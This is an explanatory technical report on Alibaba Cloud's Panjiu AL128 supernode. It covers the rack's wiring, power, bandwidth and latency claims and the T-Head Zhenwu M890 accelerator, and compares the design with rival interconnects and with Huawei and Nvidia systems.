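# Alibaba Cloud's Panjiu AL128 supernode: design, chips and comparison with Huawei and Nvidia systems

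## What a supernode is and what Alibaba announced in September 2025

The Panjiu AL128 is an AI server that Alibaba Cloud, the cloud-computing arm of China's Alibaba Group, designed for large data centres. It fills one double-width rack and holds 128 accelerators, the chips that do the heavy computation in AI. Graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Chinese sources often call them "cards". Alibaba Cloud first showed the rack on 24 September 2025 at its annual Apsara Conference in Hangzhou. It launched the rack on 20 May 2026 with the Zhenwu M890, an accelerator from T-Head, the group's chip design subsidiary (Alibaba, 2026). On 12 August 2026 it began renting out M890 supernode capacity in units of 64 accelerators, at first only in Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, according to a brief from the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经, *阿里云灵骏真武M890超节点实例正式上线，首发乌兰察布*, 2026). A second location,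 Zhongwei, opened in December, the technology site 快科技 reported (*阿里云真武M890超节点新增中卫可用区，单集群可达十万卡*, 2026).

Alibaba calls the Panjiu AL128 a supernode, which is a group of accelerators, usually dozens to hundreds, wired together tightly enough to work almost as one machine. Companies build supernodes because of how large language models use memory and how often their parts have to exchange data.

### Why one chip is not enough

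A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and the accelerators that run it have to keep them in their own fast memory. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has more than a trillion parameters, which take up more than 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. An M890 accelerator has 144 gigabytes of memory, so storing the parameters takes at least seven chips, or fourteen at two bytes per parameter.

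The chips also need memory for the conversation. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and answers a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel, thousands of tokens at once, and the chips' arithmetic speed limits how fast this goes. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips have to reread the parameters in use and the stored data about all earlier tokens, so memory size and speed matter more.

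That stored data is the KV cache. Each attention layer, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another, computes "key" and "value" vectors for every token, and the cache keeps them so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at each step. In a standard design, the number of bytes stored per token is 2 × layers × key-value heads × vector length × bytes per number. A hypothetical model with 60 layers, 8 key-value heads, vectors of 128 numbers and two bytes per number would need 245,760 bytes per token, about a quarter of a megabyte. A single conversation of 100,000 tokens would then fill about 25 gigabytes, a sixth of an M890's memory, and a busy service holds many conversations at once.

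Some operators run the two phases on different groups of accelerators because the phases strain different parts of a chip. Alibaba Cloud describes this arrangement for its Qwen models in a technical article on the AL128 and its wiring. The prefill group needs computing power and relatively little cache, the decode group needs cache capacity and bandwidth, and the KV cache has to move from one group to the other.

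The heaviest traffic comes from mixture-of-experts models. Many layers in these models contain a set of separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. This keeps the computation per token low while the total number of parameters grows. The number of experts has grown quickly. Alibaba Cloud's *UPN512技术架构白皮书v1.0* (2025), a white paper on a later interconnect design, lists 8 in Mixtral-8x7B, 128 in Qwen3 and 256 in DeepSeek-V3.

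Expert parallelism means placing different experts on different accelerators. At each mixture-of-experts layer, the chip that holds a token's current data sends it to the chips with the chosen experts. Those chips process it and send the results back before the next layer can start. A model with 60 such layers needs 120 transfers in sequence for every token it generates, so each extra microsecond of delay per transfer adds 120 microseconds to every token.

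Spreading the experts over more accelerators leaves each chip with more memory for the KV cache and fewer parameters to read at each step. With 256 experts per layer, each chip holds 32 from every layer when there are 8 accelerators, but only 4 when there are 64. More data then has to travel between chips, so the speed of the links matters a great deal. If the 64 accelerators are split equally among eight ordinary servers and the router's choices are spread evenly, only one choice in eight lands in the server where the token already is. The other seven go over the slower network between servers. In a supernode of 64 accelerators, all eight stay on the fast links.

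Alibaba Cloud follows this reasoning in sizing its supernodes. It estimates that a single inference task (running a trained model) needs 8 to 32 GPUs for a model like Qwen3-Max, but says 32 to 128 give a better user experience when expert parallelism and long conversations are involved. It expects supernodes of 64 to 128 chips to cover most inference for about three years. These are the vendor's engineering judgements, and the article gives no measurements to support them.

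### Scale-up and scale-out

An AI server usually holds eight accelerators. Alibaba Cloud describes this design as centered on the central processors (CPUs), which connect to the GPUs over PCIe, the standard connection for add-in cards, and control the network cards that carry data out of the server. The GPUs can also have faster links to each other. A scale-up domain is a set of accelerators that can directly access each other's memory over the fastest links. Alibaba Cloud says older domains had 8 to 16 GPUs. Operators build larger systems by connecting many domains through a slower scale-out network.

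Scale-up and scale-out connections differ in method as well as speed. Inside a scale-up domain, the chips use memory semantics, which means one accelerator reads or writes another's memory with the same load and store commands it uses for its own. Between domains, chips usually communicate through remote direct memory access (RDMA). As *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains, RDMA lets a network card move data directly between the memories of two servers with little work for the CPUs. It can run over InfiniBand, a dedicated type of network, or over Ethernet. The sending side still has to operate the network card, though, and Alibaba Cloud points out that GPUs are bad at this control work and waste computing cores on it. At the AL128's design limits, each GPU's scale-up connection has 35 times the capacity of its scale-out connection.

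A supernode enlarges the scale-up domain. Alibaba Cloud still provides a scale-out network for training and for clusters of many racks, and a separate data-centre network carries user requests, stored data and backups. TechRadar's *Rent a supernode by the hour* describes a supernode as accelerators that software treats as "one very large chip". That description is roughly right but slightly overstated, because someone still has to decide which accelerator holds each of a model's experts, and a chip reaches its own memory faster than a neighbour's.

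A supernode can also be built from small nodes joined by fast links. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 consists of nodes with eight accelerators each, and *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) shows that switch chips on every node extend the fast links to the rest of the machine. By the summer of 2026, supernodes had become common in China. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July, almost every major computing vendor displayed one, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026).

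### The Panjiu line before the AL128

Panjiu began as a name for general cloud servers. Alibaba (2021) announced the line at the Apsara Conference on 19 October 2021, alongside the Yitian 710, a 128-core server CPU from T-Head. The design separated computing from storage so that Alibaba Cloud could build and expand each independently. The company intended the servers for general-purpose computing, specialised AI computing and high-performance storage. It listed containerised applications, which are software in self-contained packages that a cloud can start and move easily, as typical workloads, and did not mention large language models.

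Alibaba Cloud later also used the name for the Panjiu Predictable Network, a data-centre network with the company's own switches, network cards and version of RDMA. A Panjiu AI storage server appeared at the same 2025 conference as the AL128. 李 (2025), in *英特尔与阿里云深度合作 CPU重新定义“中央调度”*, lists it among Alibaba Cloud's joint projects with Intel. The server supports memory pooling over CXL 2.0, a standard that lets several processors share a pool of memory.

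The AL128's direct predecessor was an AI server with up to 16 GPUs per machine. The figure comes from a project description for the World Internet Conference that China Daily (2024) carried in December 2024. Alibaba Cloud evidently wrote the description, which refers to the company as "we" and calls the server newly launched. Reports from August 2026 also give 16 as the earlier size, but for the scale-up domain rather than the machine. TechRadar reports that the domain grew from 16 cards with T-Head's previous accelerator, the Zhenwu 810E, to 64 with the M890. The 2024 description doesn't say whether all 16 GPUs shared one scale-up domain, but it seems likely that they did, since Alibaba Cloud cites a size of 8 to 16 for older domains.

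An AL128 rack holds 128 accelerators, eight times as many as a 16-accelerator machine, but the scale-up domain grew only fourfold, from 16 to 64. The technical article describes an AL128 with two separate domains of 64 accelerators, which Alibaba calls AL64. A single domain of 128 was still to come.

### The announcement of 24 September 2025

Zhou Jingren, Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, announced seven new AI models and a partnership with Nvidia on the same day as the rack, as Caixin reported in *Alibaba Bets Big on ‘AI + Cloud’ With New Models, Nvidia Deal* (2025). In *Supernodes, not servers*, an article for the Taiwanese outlet DIGITIMES, Li called the 128-chip supernode the most-watched launch of the event. Forrester, a research firm whose analysts attended, listed it under the broader name Panjiu AI Infra 2.0. Alibaba's own English-language summary, published five days later,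 omitted Panjiu and covered HPN8.0 instead, a new network with up to 800 gigabits per second of throughput.

Alibaba Cloud made these claims for the machine:

- one cabinet supports 128 AI chips;
- the open architecture works with several kinds of AI chip;
- the rack includes Alibaba's CIPU 2.0 processor and its EIC/MOC high-performance network cards;
- scale-up bandwidth reaches the level of petabits per second;
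- latency is about a hundred nanoseconds.

Alibaba also said that inference runs 50% faster than on a traditional architecture with the same computing power. All of these specifications came from Alibaba and described a machine on display at an exhibition.

The bandwidth must be a total for many chips, since a petabit is 1,000 terabits and Alibaba Cloud's design allows at most 28 terabits per second for a single GPU. The latency figure is harder to interpret. A signal takes roughly five nanoseconds to travel a metre of cable, so 100 nanoseconds is physically plausible inside one rack, where most of the delay arises in the electronics. But Alibaba Cloud did not say which two points it measured between, how large the message was or how heavily the links were loaded. Getting a signal through a switch chip in 100 nanoseconds would be a very different achievement from moving data between two accelerators'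 memories in that time.

The Cloud Infrastructure Processing Unit (CIPU) has more to do with renting out computers than with AI. A cloud company divides physical machines among many customers and needs software to keep them apart and give each one a network and disks. That software once ran on the same CPUs the company wanted to rent out. Yang recalls in *A Detailed Explanation about Alibaba Cloud CIPU* that under Xen, an early program of this type, it used half of the CPU's capacity, leaving Alibaba Cloud only the other half to sell. The CIPU does this work in dedicated hardware. It forwards traffic on customers' private networks, connects servers to remote disks, encrypts data and offers RDMA to cloud customers. Alibaba Cloud introduced it in 2022, when it was already running in a handful of data centres, according to Yu in *Alibaba Cloud Unveils New Cloud Infrastructure to Power Data Centers*.

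Other cloud companies use similar processors under names such as DPU and SmartNIC. Guan, Hu and colleagues explain in *ZOC*, an Alibaba Cloud paper, that such cards let a provider offer whole physical machines as well as virtual ones. Alibaba Cloud also uses CIPU 2.0 outside the supernode. Its product guide, *GPU-accelerated compute-optimized instance families*, lists the processor in an ordinary rented GPU server.

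Alibaba Cloud's *Big picture of machine learning technology* assigns storage and network virtualisation to the MOC card. The role of EIC is less clear, and the technical article on the AL128 does not use the term. The article describes four network cards in each GPU node for the scale-out network and one "intelligent" card in each CPU node for the data-centre network. EIC is plausibly the GPU-side card and MOC the CPU-side one, though Alibaba Cloud has not confirmed this. Neither card contributes to the petabit figure, because scale-up traffic runs through separate switches.

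The launch was also part of an existing Alibaba plan to spend RMB 380 billion (about US$53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. At the conference, Eddie Wu, chairman and chief executive of Alibaba Cloud Intelligence, reaffirmed the plan, and the company said it would spend more than that sum (Alibaba, 2025). Alibaba did not say how much of the money was for Panjiu racks.

Alibaba Cloud's technical article also omits the price, the number of racks in service and measured power consumption. The company says the system is compatible with mainstream GPUs and can support several rival interconnects, including Nvidia's and Huawei's, but it does not name the accelerator in the rack it exhibited in Hangzhou. Forrester's account of the conference does not name it either. The M890 formally debuted eight months later, so its use in the 2026 product does not show which chip was in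 the exhibited rack.

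## How the rack is wired, powered and cooled

Alibaba Cloud's technical article on the AL128 is the most detailed public account of the rack's interior. Most of its figures are design limits, so a machine in service can have fewer links, run them more slowly or draw less power.

### Layout, power and cooling

Alibaba Cloud designed the double-width rack for 128 to 144 accelerators. Seen from the front, the accelerators and the switches that connect them are on the left, and the CPUs and power supplies are on the right. Each kind of part has its own removable units, called nodes. An ordinary AI server holds CPUs and accelerators in one box in a fixed ratio, but the AL128's operator can choose whether one operating system controls 8, 16 or 32 accelerators, and can upgrade the CPUs and accelerators independently.

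The power nodes supply up to 350 kilowatts (kW) through busbars, thick metal bars from which the other nodes draw current. This is 2.7 kW per accelerator in a rack of 128, or 2.4 kW in a rack of 144, but the CPUs, switches and network cards use the same supply. Liquid cooling can remove up to 2 kW of heat from each accelerator. If all 128 ran at that limit, they would use 256 kW, leaving 94 kW for everything else.

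The 350 kW figure is the rack's power capacity, not its consumption. If each accelerator drew 1 kW, for example, the 128 chips would use 128 kW, a little over a third of that capacity.

The cooling limit is higher, at 500 kW, although a rack that draws 350 kW gives off only about 350 kW of heat. The extra 150 kW is probably spare capacity for later versions with a stronger power supply, but Alibaba Cloud does not explain it. The company does say that a single rack of 128 GPUs is already close to the limits of power, cooling and space.

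### Two groups of 64

In the first AL128, fast links join the upper 64 accelerators into one scale-up domain and the lower 64 into another, so a chip in one domain has no direct access to memory in the other.

If an operator spread the experts of a mixture-of-experts model evenly over all 128 chips, about half of the expert traffic would have to cross between the two groups. That traffic would presumably use the scale-out network, where each GPU has a thirty-fifth of the capacity it has within its group. Running a separate copy of the model in each group would usually make more sense. According to TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud makes its M890 AI supernode available in China* (2026), the 64-card rental units of August 2026 each have fast internal links, which fits this structure.

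In its article, Alibaba Cloud describes a domain as having 64 to 72 GPUs in 16 to 17 nodes of four GPUs each. The upper limits are inconsistent, because 17 nodes hold only 68 GPUs and 72 GPUs would need 18 nodes. The figures for the standard arrangement, 64 GPUs in 16 nodes, are consistent.

### The wiring, port by port

Each domain has 16 GPU nodes at the front and eight switch nodes at the rear. Alibaba Cloud calls the arrangement orthogonal because the two kinds of node meet at right angles. Each GPU node meets every switch node at one point, and connectors at these 128 points (16 × 8) join the nodes directly, without cables.

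In Alibaba Cloud's example, the connections run as follows:

- ports 0 and 8 of every GPU go to switch node 0;
- ports 1 and 9 go to switch node 1;
- the remaining ports follow the same pattern, up to ports 7 and 15, which go to switch node 7.

A switch node therefore connects to two ports on each of 64 GPUs, or 128 ports in total. It contains two 64-port switch chips, so each chip can have one port for every GPU in the domain. Data sent between any two GPUs crosses exactly one switch chip, entering through the sender's port and leaving through the receiver's. Alibaba Cloud calls this single-stage switching. The domain has 16 switch chips, so there are 16 parallel routes between any pair of GPUs. The company describes the network as non-blocking, meaning that all the GPUs can send at full speed at once. They can still slow each other down if many of them send to the same destination.

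The two groups can't simply merge because a 64-port chip has no port for a 65th accelerator. According to the UALink Consortium's *UALink 1.0 White Paper* (2025), each switch port connects to a different accelerator, so the number of ports has to match the number of accelerators. Linking the existing chips to one another would join the groups, but some data would then cross more than one chip. To keep a single switching stage in the planned domain of 128 accelerators, Alibaba Cloud needs chips with 128 ports. The rack would then use 16 chips instead of today's 32, and each would have to carry twice as much traffic. Splitting every port of an existing chip in two wouldn't help. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a survey of scale-up designs with co-authors from Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, points out that this adds ports without adding capacity.

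The direct connectors also lose less signal than cables would, and they make repairs easier. Alibaba Cloud says a technician can replace one node in minutes, whereas older designs required hours of work on the whole rack. If a switch node fails, each GPU loses two of its 16 ports, or an eighth of its scale-up bandwidth. The protocol and the software determine whether a running job survives the failure.

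### The bandwidth ceiling

Each port consists of several high-speed lanes, and a circuit called a SerDes drives each lane. The design allows up to 128 SerDes per GPU, each running at 112 or 224 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). Multiplying these figures gives the maximum bandwidths below, in terabits (Tbit/s) and petabits (Pbit/s) per second.

| Lane speed | One accelerator (128 lanes) | One domain of 64 | Both domains |
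|---|---|---|---|
| 112 Gbit/s | 14.3 Tbit/s | 0.92 Pbit/s | 1.8 Pbit/s |
| 224 Gbit/s | 28.7 Tbit/s | 1.8 Pbit/s | 3.7 Pbit/s |

Alibaba Cloud rounds the figures for one accelerator to 14 and 28 Tbit/s. The launch claim of petabit-level bandwidth is therefore correct for the whole rack if its accelerators use every lane. But that total combines two separate networks, and at the lower lane speed neither reaches a petabit alone.

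Alibaba Cloud doesn't say whether it counts one direction or both. A SerDes usually contains a transmitter and a receiver, in which case 128 of them carry 14 or 28 Tbit/s each way. If the company counted transmitters and receivers separately, half of the total would go each way, or 0.92 Pbit/s for the whole rack at the lower speed. Architects' Tech Alliance's *How xPU Scale‑Up Networks Are Redefining AI Training Efficiency* notes that Nvidia's usual figure for its Blackwell GPUs, 1.8 terabytes per second, covers both directions. Comparisons between vendors can therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

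Real accelerators can also fall well short of the ceiling. According to Xu and colleagues, the M890 in the 2026 product has 800 gigabytes per second (6.4 Tbit/s) of chip-to-chip bandwidth. That is less than half of the lower figure.

The four scale-out network cards in each GPU node provide 400 to 800 Gbit/s per GPU. Alibaba Cloud gives a total of 25.6 to 51.2 Tbit/s for traffic between supernodes, which is the sum for 64 GPUs. A full rack of 128 would have twice as much. The company also promises at least 10 Tbit/s between GPUs "within supernodes and between supernodes", but a single GPU could reach that only inside a domain, because its scale-out connection is limited to 0.8 Tbit/s. The data-centre card in each CPU node also runs at 400 to 800 Gbit/s.

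### Why one stage, and why 64 to 128

Alibaba Cloud argues for a single switch stage mainly because it reduces delay. In the usual two-stage layout, accelerators connect to a first level of switches, and a second level connects those switches. Data travelling between accelerators on different first-level switches crosses three switch chips.

Xu and colleagues estimate how long each exchange between accelerators can take, using Meta's 126-layer Llama 3.1 405B as an example. They assume that the accelerators must complete two exchanges per layer, one after the other, and that communication can take a tenth of the 10 to 25 milliseconds allowed per token. That leaves 1 to 2.5 milliseconds for all 252 exchanges, or about 4 to 10 microseconds each. Assuming a switch chip takes a quarter of a microsecond, the two extra chips would add half a microsecond one way, or 5 to 13% of the time available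 for each exchange.

That is a real drawback, but it hardly justifies Alibaba Cloud's verdict that two-stage switching is "of little significance". Huawei used a second stage in CloudMatrix 384 and got a much larger domain in return. A single stage has other advantages, though. Switches don't need to choose between routes, and when a link fails, the accelerators can use the remaining ones without complicated rerouting.

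Alibaba Cloud bases its preferred domain size on the models it expects to run. It considers 32 GPUs enough for video generators such as its own Wan2.2, which have fewer parameters and need mostly computing power. For language models, it expects 10 trillion parameters to be common within two to three years and considers about 128 GPUs per domain the best compromise. Memory requirements support this choice if each parameter takes up one byte. Such a model then needs 10,000 gigabytes, more than the 9,216 available on 64 accelerators with 144 gigabytes each. With 128 accelerators, 18,432 gigabytes are available, which leaves room for the KV cache. At half a byte per parameter, 64 accelerators would be enough.

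Jiemian News' *From chips to systems* reported from the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference that most supernodes deployed in China so far have fewer than 100 accelerators. A speaker there from MetaX, a Chinese chip company, said that 64 were enough for many current models and that more could add unnecessary cost. MetaX sells a 64-card cabinet but also offers an expansion to 128 cards.

### ALink, UALink and Ethernet

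ALink is Alibaba's scale-up interconnect system. BestHub's *How Alibaba’s ALink System and UPN512 Architecture Redefine AI Scale‑Up Networking* divides it into a data part that uses UALink to carry traffic between accelerators and a control part that manages the network.

UALink is an open standard from a consortium of more than 120 companies, according to *How UALink 2.0 and CXL Are Redefining AI Scale‑Up Interconnects*. Version 1.0, from April 2025, provides 200 Gbit/s per lane and supports up to 1,024 accelerators in a domain, a limit set by the 10-bit number that identifies each accelerator. UALink does not allow links between switches, so a switched domain has a single stage and its size is limited by the available switch chips. In *Innovating AI Infrastructures with UALink*, Kong, Alibaba Cloud's chief architect for these links, gives an engineering reason for the company's support: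 the protocol is simple enough to reduce the chip area and power that each accelerator uses for communication.

The rack's design supports UALink, but not every AL128 necessarily uses it. The 2026 version has T-Head's own ICN Switch, which supports a proprietary protocol.

Alibaba Cloud argues against using Ethernet for scale-up links. It wants accelerators to read and write remote memory without translating each request into network messages, and it wants the link to recover from errors by itself. It names credit-based flow control as one suitable technique. The receiver reports its free buffer space to the sender, which transmits no more than that, so data isn't lost for lack of room.

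The article then criticizes three protocols from the Ethernet camp: UEC, SUE and ETH+. Alibaba Cloud finds it ironic that their designers still call them Ethernet after abandoning the Ethernet frame format and even changing the preamble, the bit pattern that precedes each frame. The criticism of ETH+ is strange because, as Huanqiu's *国内首个高通量以太网协议出炉 可提升智算网络30%性能* reported, Alibaba Cloud founded the alliance behind it together with the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and T-Head is a member. The alliance gave the opposite account of the preamble, saying that redefining it lets ETH+ and standard Ethernet work efficiently in the same network.

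The two camps' technologies are more alike than this dispute suggests. UALink uses Ethernet's standard physical layer, which puts bits on the wire, and replaces only the layers above it. Several newer Ethernet-based protocols have credit-based flow control too. Xu and colleagues also compared how many bytes each protocol needs to send 256 bytes of data. RDMA over ordinary Ethernet needs 334, an efficiency of 77%, while SUE, a modified form of Ethernet, reaches at most 90 to 92%. UALink packs data into 640-byte units, so a transfer sent alone is only 40% efficient, though efficiency improves when several transfers share a unit.

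### The rival design from Alibaba's network team

Alibaba Cloud's network team released a very different plan at the same conference. Its UPN512 design connects 512 accelerators, and later more than 1,000, through Ethernet switches and optical fibre, using the ETH+ protocol. Alibaba Cloud's *How Alibaba’s UPN512 Redefines AI Scale‑Up Networking with Optical Interconnects* argues against dense copper racks. Copper links are short, so all the accelerators have to sit close together. This makes the rack hard to manufacture, power and cool, and means a fault can affect more of the system. Fibre would let operators use separate boxes in standard cabinets.

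Alibaba Cloud's white paper says UPN512 also has a single stage, although Xu and colleagues list it as a two-stage design. The white paper is the better authority on Alibaba Cloud's own architecture, and a single stage is feasible with existing chips. Broadcom (2026) lists an Ethernet switch chip with 512 ports of 200 Gbit/s. Each of 512 accelerators could connect to one port on each of 32 such chips, which would give every accelerator 6.4 Tbit/s. The AL128 uses the same wiring principle, but each of its domains is one-eighth the size.

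Dennis Cai, Alibaba Cloud's head of network research and development, had already presented UPN in Beijing that August. According to the SONiC Foundation's *SONiC AI Summit 2025 Recap* (2025), UPN removes a weakness of "mini-computer-like" systems, in which one failed switch node can paralyse everything. The recap does not name the AL128, and the criticism fits its wiring poorly, because if one switch node fails, the other seven still connect every GPU in the domain.

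The network team's own analysis favours copper on cost at the AL128's size. According to Architects' Tech Alliance, which repeats the analysis, copper costs roughly half as much as optics for up to 64 to 128 accelerators, including switches, and copper links fail about a sixth as often as conventional optical ones. Above 128 accelerators, a single optical layer becomes cheaper than a mix of copper and fibre. The choice between the two designs therefore depends largely on how soon customers will need domains of more than 128 accelerators.

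### When optics would replace copper

The AL128's designers also expect to move to optics eventually. Alibaba Cloud gives no year but names three conditions that would make the change likely: domains of 256 GPUs, lanes of 448 Gbit/s, and optical links that cost about as much as copper cables. It says models of more than 100 trillion parameters would need domains of 256 to 512 GPUs, which no longer fit in one rack. At 200 Gbit/s per lane, passive copper cables can't cover the usual distance between racks without extra chips to restore the signal, and those chips add delay and consume power.

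There are three main ways to attach the optics. Linear pluggable modules (LPO) plug into the front panel and have no signal-processing chip. Near-packaged optics (NPO) sit on the circuit board close to the accelerator or switch chip, and co-packaged optics (CPO) share a package with it. Alibaba Cloud prefers NPO because it keeps the electrical path short and, unlike CPO, doesn't require chip makers to build optical parts into their products. The network team also chose NPO, along with LPO, for UPN512.

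Reliability is the main worry with optical parts because they are sensitive to heat and dust. One broken fibre in a bundle could also force a technician to replace the whole bundle. Alibaba Cloud suggests liquid cooling, better seals and parts that unplug.

Larger domains might also let operators do without the scale-out network. Alibaba Cloud sketches a system in which a faster data-centre network carries the remaining traffic between domains. A new type of card would present memory in another domain as ordinary addresses, so a GPU could read it without operating a network card.

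### The claimed 50% gain in inference

In the technical article, Alibaba Cloud repeats its launch claim of 50% better inference performance than "traditional architectures" from the same computing power. It doesn't define that baseline, which is probably servers of eight GPUs joined by a scale-out network. It also doesn't specify the model, accelerator, prompt length or number of simultaneous users, or whether performance means total output or the speed of each answer. The company has published no test to support the figure.

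If it means total output, the AL128 would have to finish the same work with the same chips in 1 / 1.5, or 67%, of the time the older system needed. Faster links could do this for a mixture-of-experts model whose chips spend much of their time waiting for one another. A small model that fits in one eight-GPU server would gain much less. Alibaba Cloud is more specific elsewhere in the same article, where it reports that a shared pool of CXL memory cut the wait for the first token by 82.7% compared with MoonCake, an RDMA-based memory pool, when the KV cache already held the needed data.

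## From a rack for many chips to a Zhenwu machine, 2025 to 2026

### The promise of openness

In 2025, Alibaba Cloud presented the AL128 as a rack for other companies' chips as well as its own. In its technical article, it promised compatibility with mainstream CPUs, GPUs and switch chips, and said operators could combine CPU and GPU nodes from different platforms and generations. It also said that, in addition to UALink, the rack could carry the memory protocols of mainstream GPUs, such as Nvidia's NVLink, Huawei's UB, AMD's xCN and one it calls xLink.

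An accelerator can work in such a rack only if someone builds a four-accelerator node that fits the rack's power supply, cooling and connectors. The connectors are only electrical contacts, so they can carry any protocol that runs at a suitable lane speed. The switch chip is harder to share because it has to read the address on each piece of data, and a UALink switch can't read the addresses in NVLink traffic. Alibaba Cloud's claim therefore probably means that an operator could install different switch nodes for each brand of accelerator, rather than mix brands in one domain. The accelerator also needs compatible software, and BestHub describes ALink's control software as a common interface for Alibaba's own accelerators and third-party GPUs.

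The design allows for other companies' chips, but the machine that Alibaba launched in May 2026 relies on three T-Head products: the M890 accelerator, the ICN Switch 1.0 and the SAIL software package. Alibaba mentioned neither UALink nor any other company's accelerator in its launch statement. The cloud units that followed in August also use the M890. Alibaba Cloud may run other chips in AL128 racks in its own data centres, but neither the launch statement nor the reports on the cloud service mention any.

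Customers can still combine different chips in larger clusters. Alibaba Cloud's HPN 8.0 network supports clusters of up to 130,000 accelerators of mixed types, according to *阿里云灵骏真武 M890 超节点实例正式上线，64 卡可承载十万亿参数大模型* (钟, 2026), a report on the August launch. These clusters connect separate machines over the scale-out network, so the AL128 itself doesn't have to accept a rival's chip.

### The supply of Nvidia chips

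Nvidia's GPUs were the most obvious candidates for an open rack, but Chinese companies couldn't count on getting them. The United States introduced export controls on advanced AI chips in 2022 and later tightened them. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Donald Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful Hopper-generation chip. US officials began reviewing export applications one by one in January 2026, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips had to pass through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

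Permission did not quickly lead to deliveries. When Alibaba launched the M890 in May, ten Chinese buyers had clearance for the H200 but Nvidia had not shipped any, according to The Next Web's *Alibaba unveils the Zhenwu M890 as China’s NVIDIA alternative push hardens*. By July more buyers had licences, but Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, still described deliveries as negligible. Scrutiny from both Washington and Beijing was an obstacle to the trade.

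Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to China then rose sharply, reaching $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, the day after the US government issued new export rules, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, Ya Libnan reported.

A chip supply that opened and closed within months was unreliable for a company that plans its data centres years ahead. But export controls can't be the only reason Alibaba develops its own chips. It founded its chip unit, T-Head, in 2018, and T-Head shipped its first AI chip, the Hanguang 800, in 2019, three years before the controls.

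### From the PPU to the M890

Before the Zhenwu name became public, Alibaba's accelerator was known as the PPU, the name BestHub uses. The PPU was probably the chip T-Head now sells as the Zhenwu 810E. A T-Head roadmap in Wccftech's *Alibaba targets Nvidia Hopper with Zhenwu M890 AI chip* dates the 810E to the second quarter of 2024 and shows no other Zhenwu chip before the M890. T-Head published the 810E's specifications on 29 January 2026, amid rumours that it was preparing to go public. *T-Head Unveils Specs of Its AI Chip* (Chen, 2026) reports that the chip has 96 gigabytes of memory and exchanges data with other chips at up to 700 gigabytes per second.

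The M890 followed in May 2026 with 144 gigabytes of memory and 800 gigabytes per second of bandwidth between chips. It supports number formats from FP32, which uses 32 bits per number, down to FP4, which uses four. Training often needs the longer formats for accuracy, but inference can usually use shorter ones, which save memory and let the chip process more numbers at once.

Alibaba says the M890 delivers three times the performance of the 810E. 钟 cites company figures that give this ratio for training models for self-driving cars and robots, so it may differ for language models. Wccftech's headline gives Nvidia's H20 as the baseline instead, but T-Head's roadmap compares the M890 with the 810E.

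If the ratio is right, the M890 has three times the performance but only 14% more link bandwidth, so each unit of computation has about 38% as much bandwidth as before. Programs that constantly exchange data would gain less than threefold from the new chip alone. The larger scale-up domain partly compensates, because traffic that once had to leave a group of 16 can now stay on fast links.

Alibaba's launch statement gives no figure for floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), the usual measure of an accelerator's speed. Peddie, in *Alibaba’s T-Head builds China’s Nvidia alternative*, gives 0.6 petaflops per chip at 16-bit precision, which would be about 77 petaflops for a rack of 128. This figure may be unreliable, because the same article mistakes T-Head's shipments of all Zhenwu chips for shipments of the M890.

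The manufacturer is also unknown. The Next Web wrote in May that Chinese factories could make the M890 without US-controlled lithography equipment, but it named neither a factory nor a manufacturing process. US controls largely prevent Chinese companies from using TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip* (2026) reports that Bloomberg found it unclear whether Alibaba used SMIC, TSMC's main Chinese rival. Without that information, outsiders can't estimate how many chips Alibaba can obtain.

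### The shipped bandwidth

Alibaba's English launch statement credits the AL128 with "petabyte-per second" internal bandwidth. The M890's specifications lead to a much lower number:

- one domain: 64 × 800 gigabytes per second = 51.2 terabytes per second;
- one rack with two domains: 2 × 51.2 = 102.4 terabytes per second.

The rack total is about a tenth of a petabyte per second, or 0.82 petabits per second, which is close to the "petabit" level that Alibaba Cloud claimed in 2025. Someone most likely wrote bytes instead of bits. Even at the design's highest lane speed, the 3.7 petabits per second calculated earlier for a full rack equal less than half a petabyte per second. 快科技 directly supports the figure for one domain, giving 51.2 terabytes per second as the internal bandwidth of a 64-chip cloud unit.

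The ICN Switch's specifications are consistent with this result. Each switch chip carries 25.6 terabits per second and serves groups of 64 accelerators, so sixteen chips carry 409.6 terabits, or 51.2 terabytes, per second. If each chip has 64 ports, each port would run at 400 gigabits per second. An M890 with one port to each of the 16 switches would then have 6.4 terabits per second, which matches its stated 800 gigabytes per second.

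This matches the wiring that Alibaba Cloud described in 2025, with eight switch nodes per domain and two switch chips in each. It remains an inference, because T-Head has not published the number of ICN Switches in the rack. If the company's figure for the switch covers one direction and its figure for the accelerator covers both, eight switches would be enough. The 2025 design also allows for that, with one chip in each node.

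ICN Switch 1.0 can connect at most 64 accelerators. China Daily reported at launch that the server could link 128 chips and make them work "like a single chip", but with a single switching stage, that description fits each half of the rack and not the whole.

### In service

In May, Alibaba offered the AL128 only through Bailian, its platform for using AI models over the internet. Bailian customers pay for a model's output and don't manage the hardware. The August launch gave customers direct access to the hardware, in units of 64 accelerators with a combined 9,216 gigabytes of memory. 钟 describes the launch as the first time Alibaba Cloud had offered supernode computing through its public cloud.

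Alibaba Cloud says the delay between two chips is less than 150 nanoseconds. That is more specific than the "about a hundred" given in 2025 or the "hundreds of nanoseconds" China Daily reported in May, but the company still hasn't described how it measured the delay.

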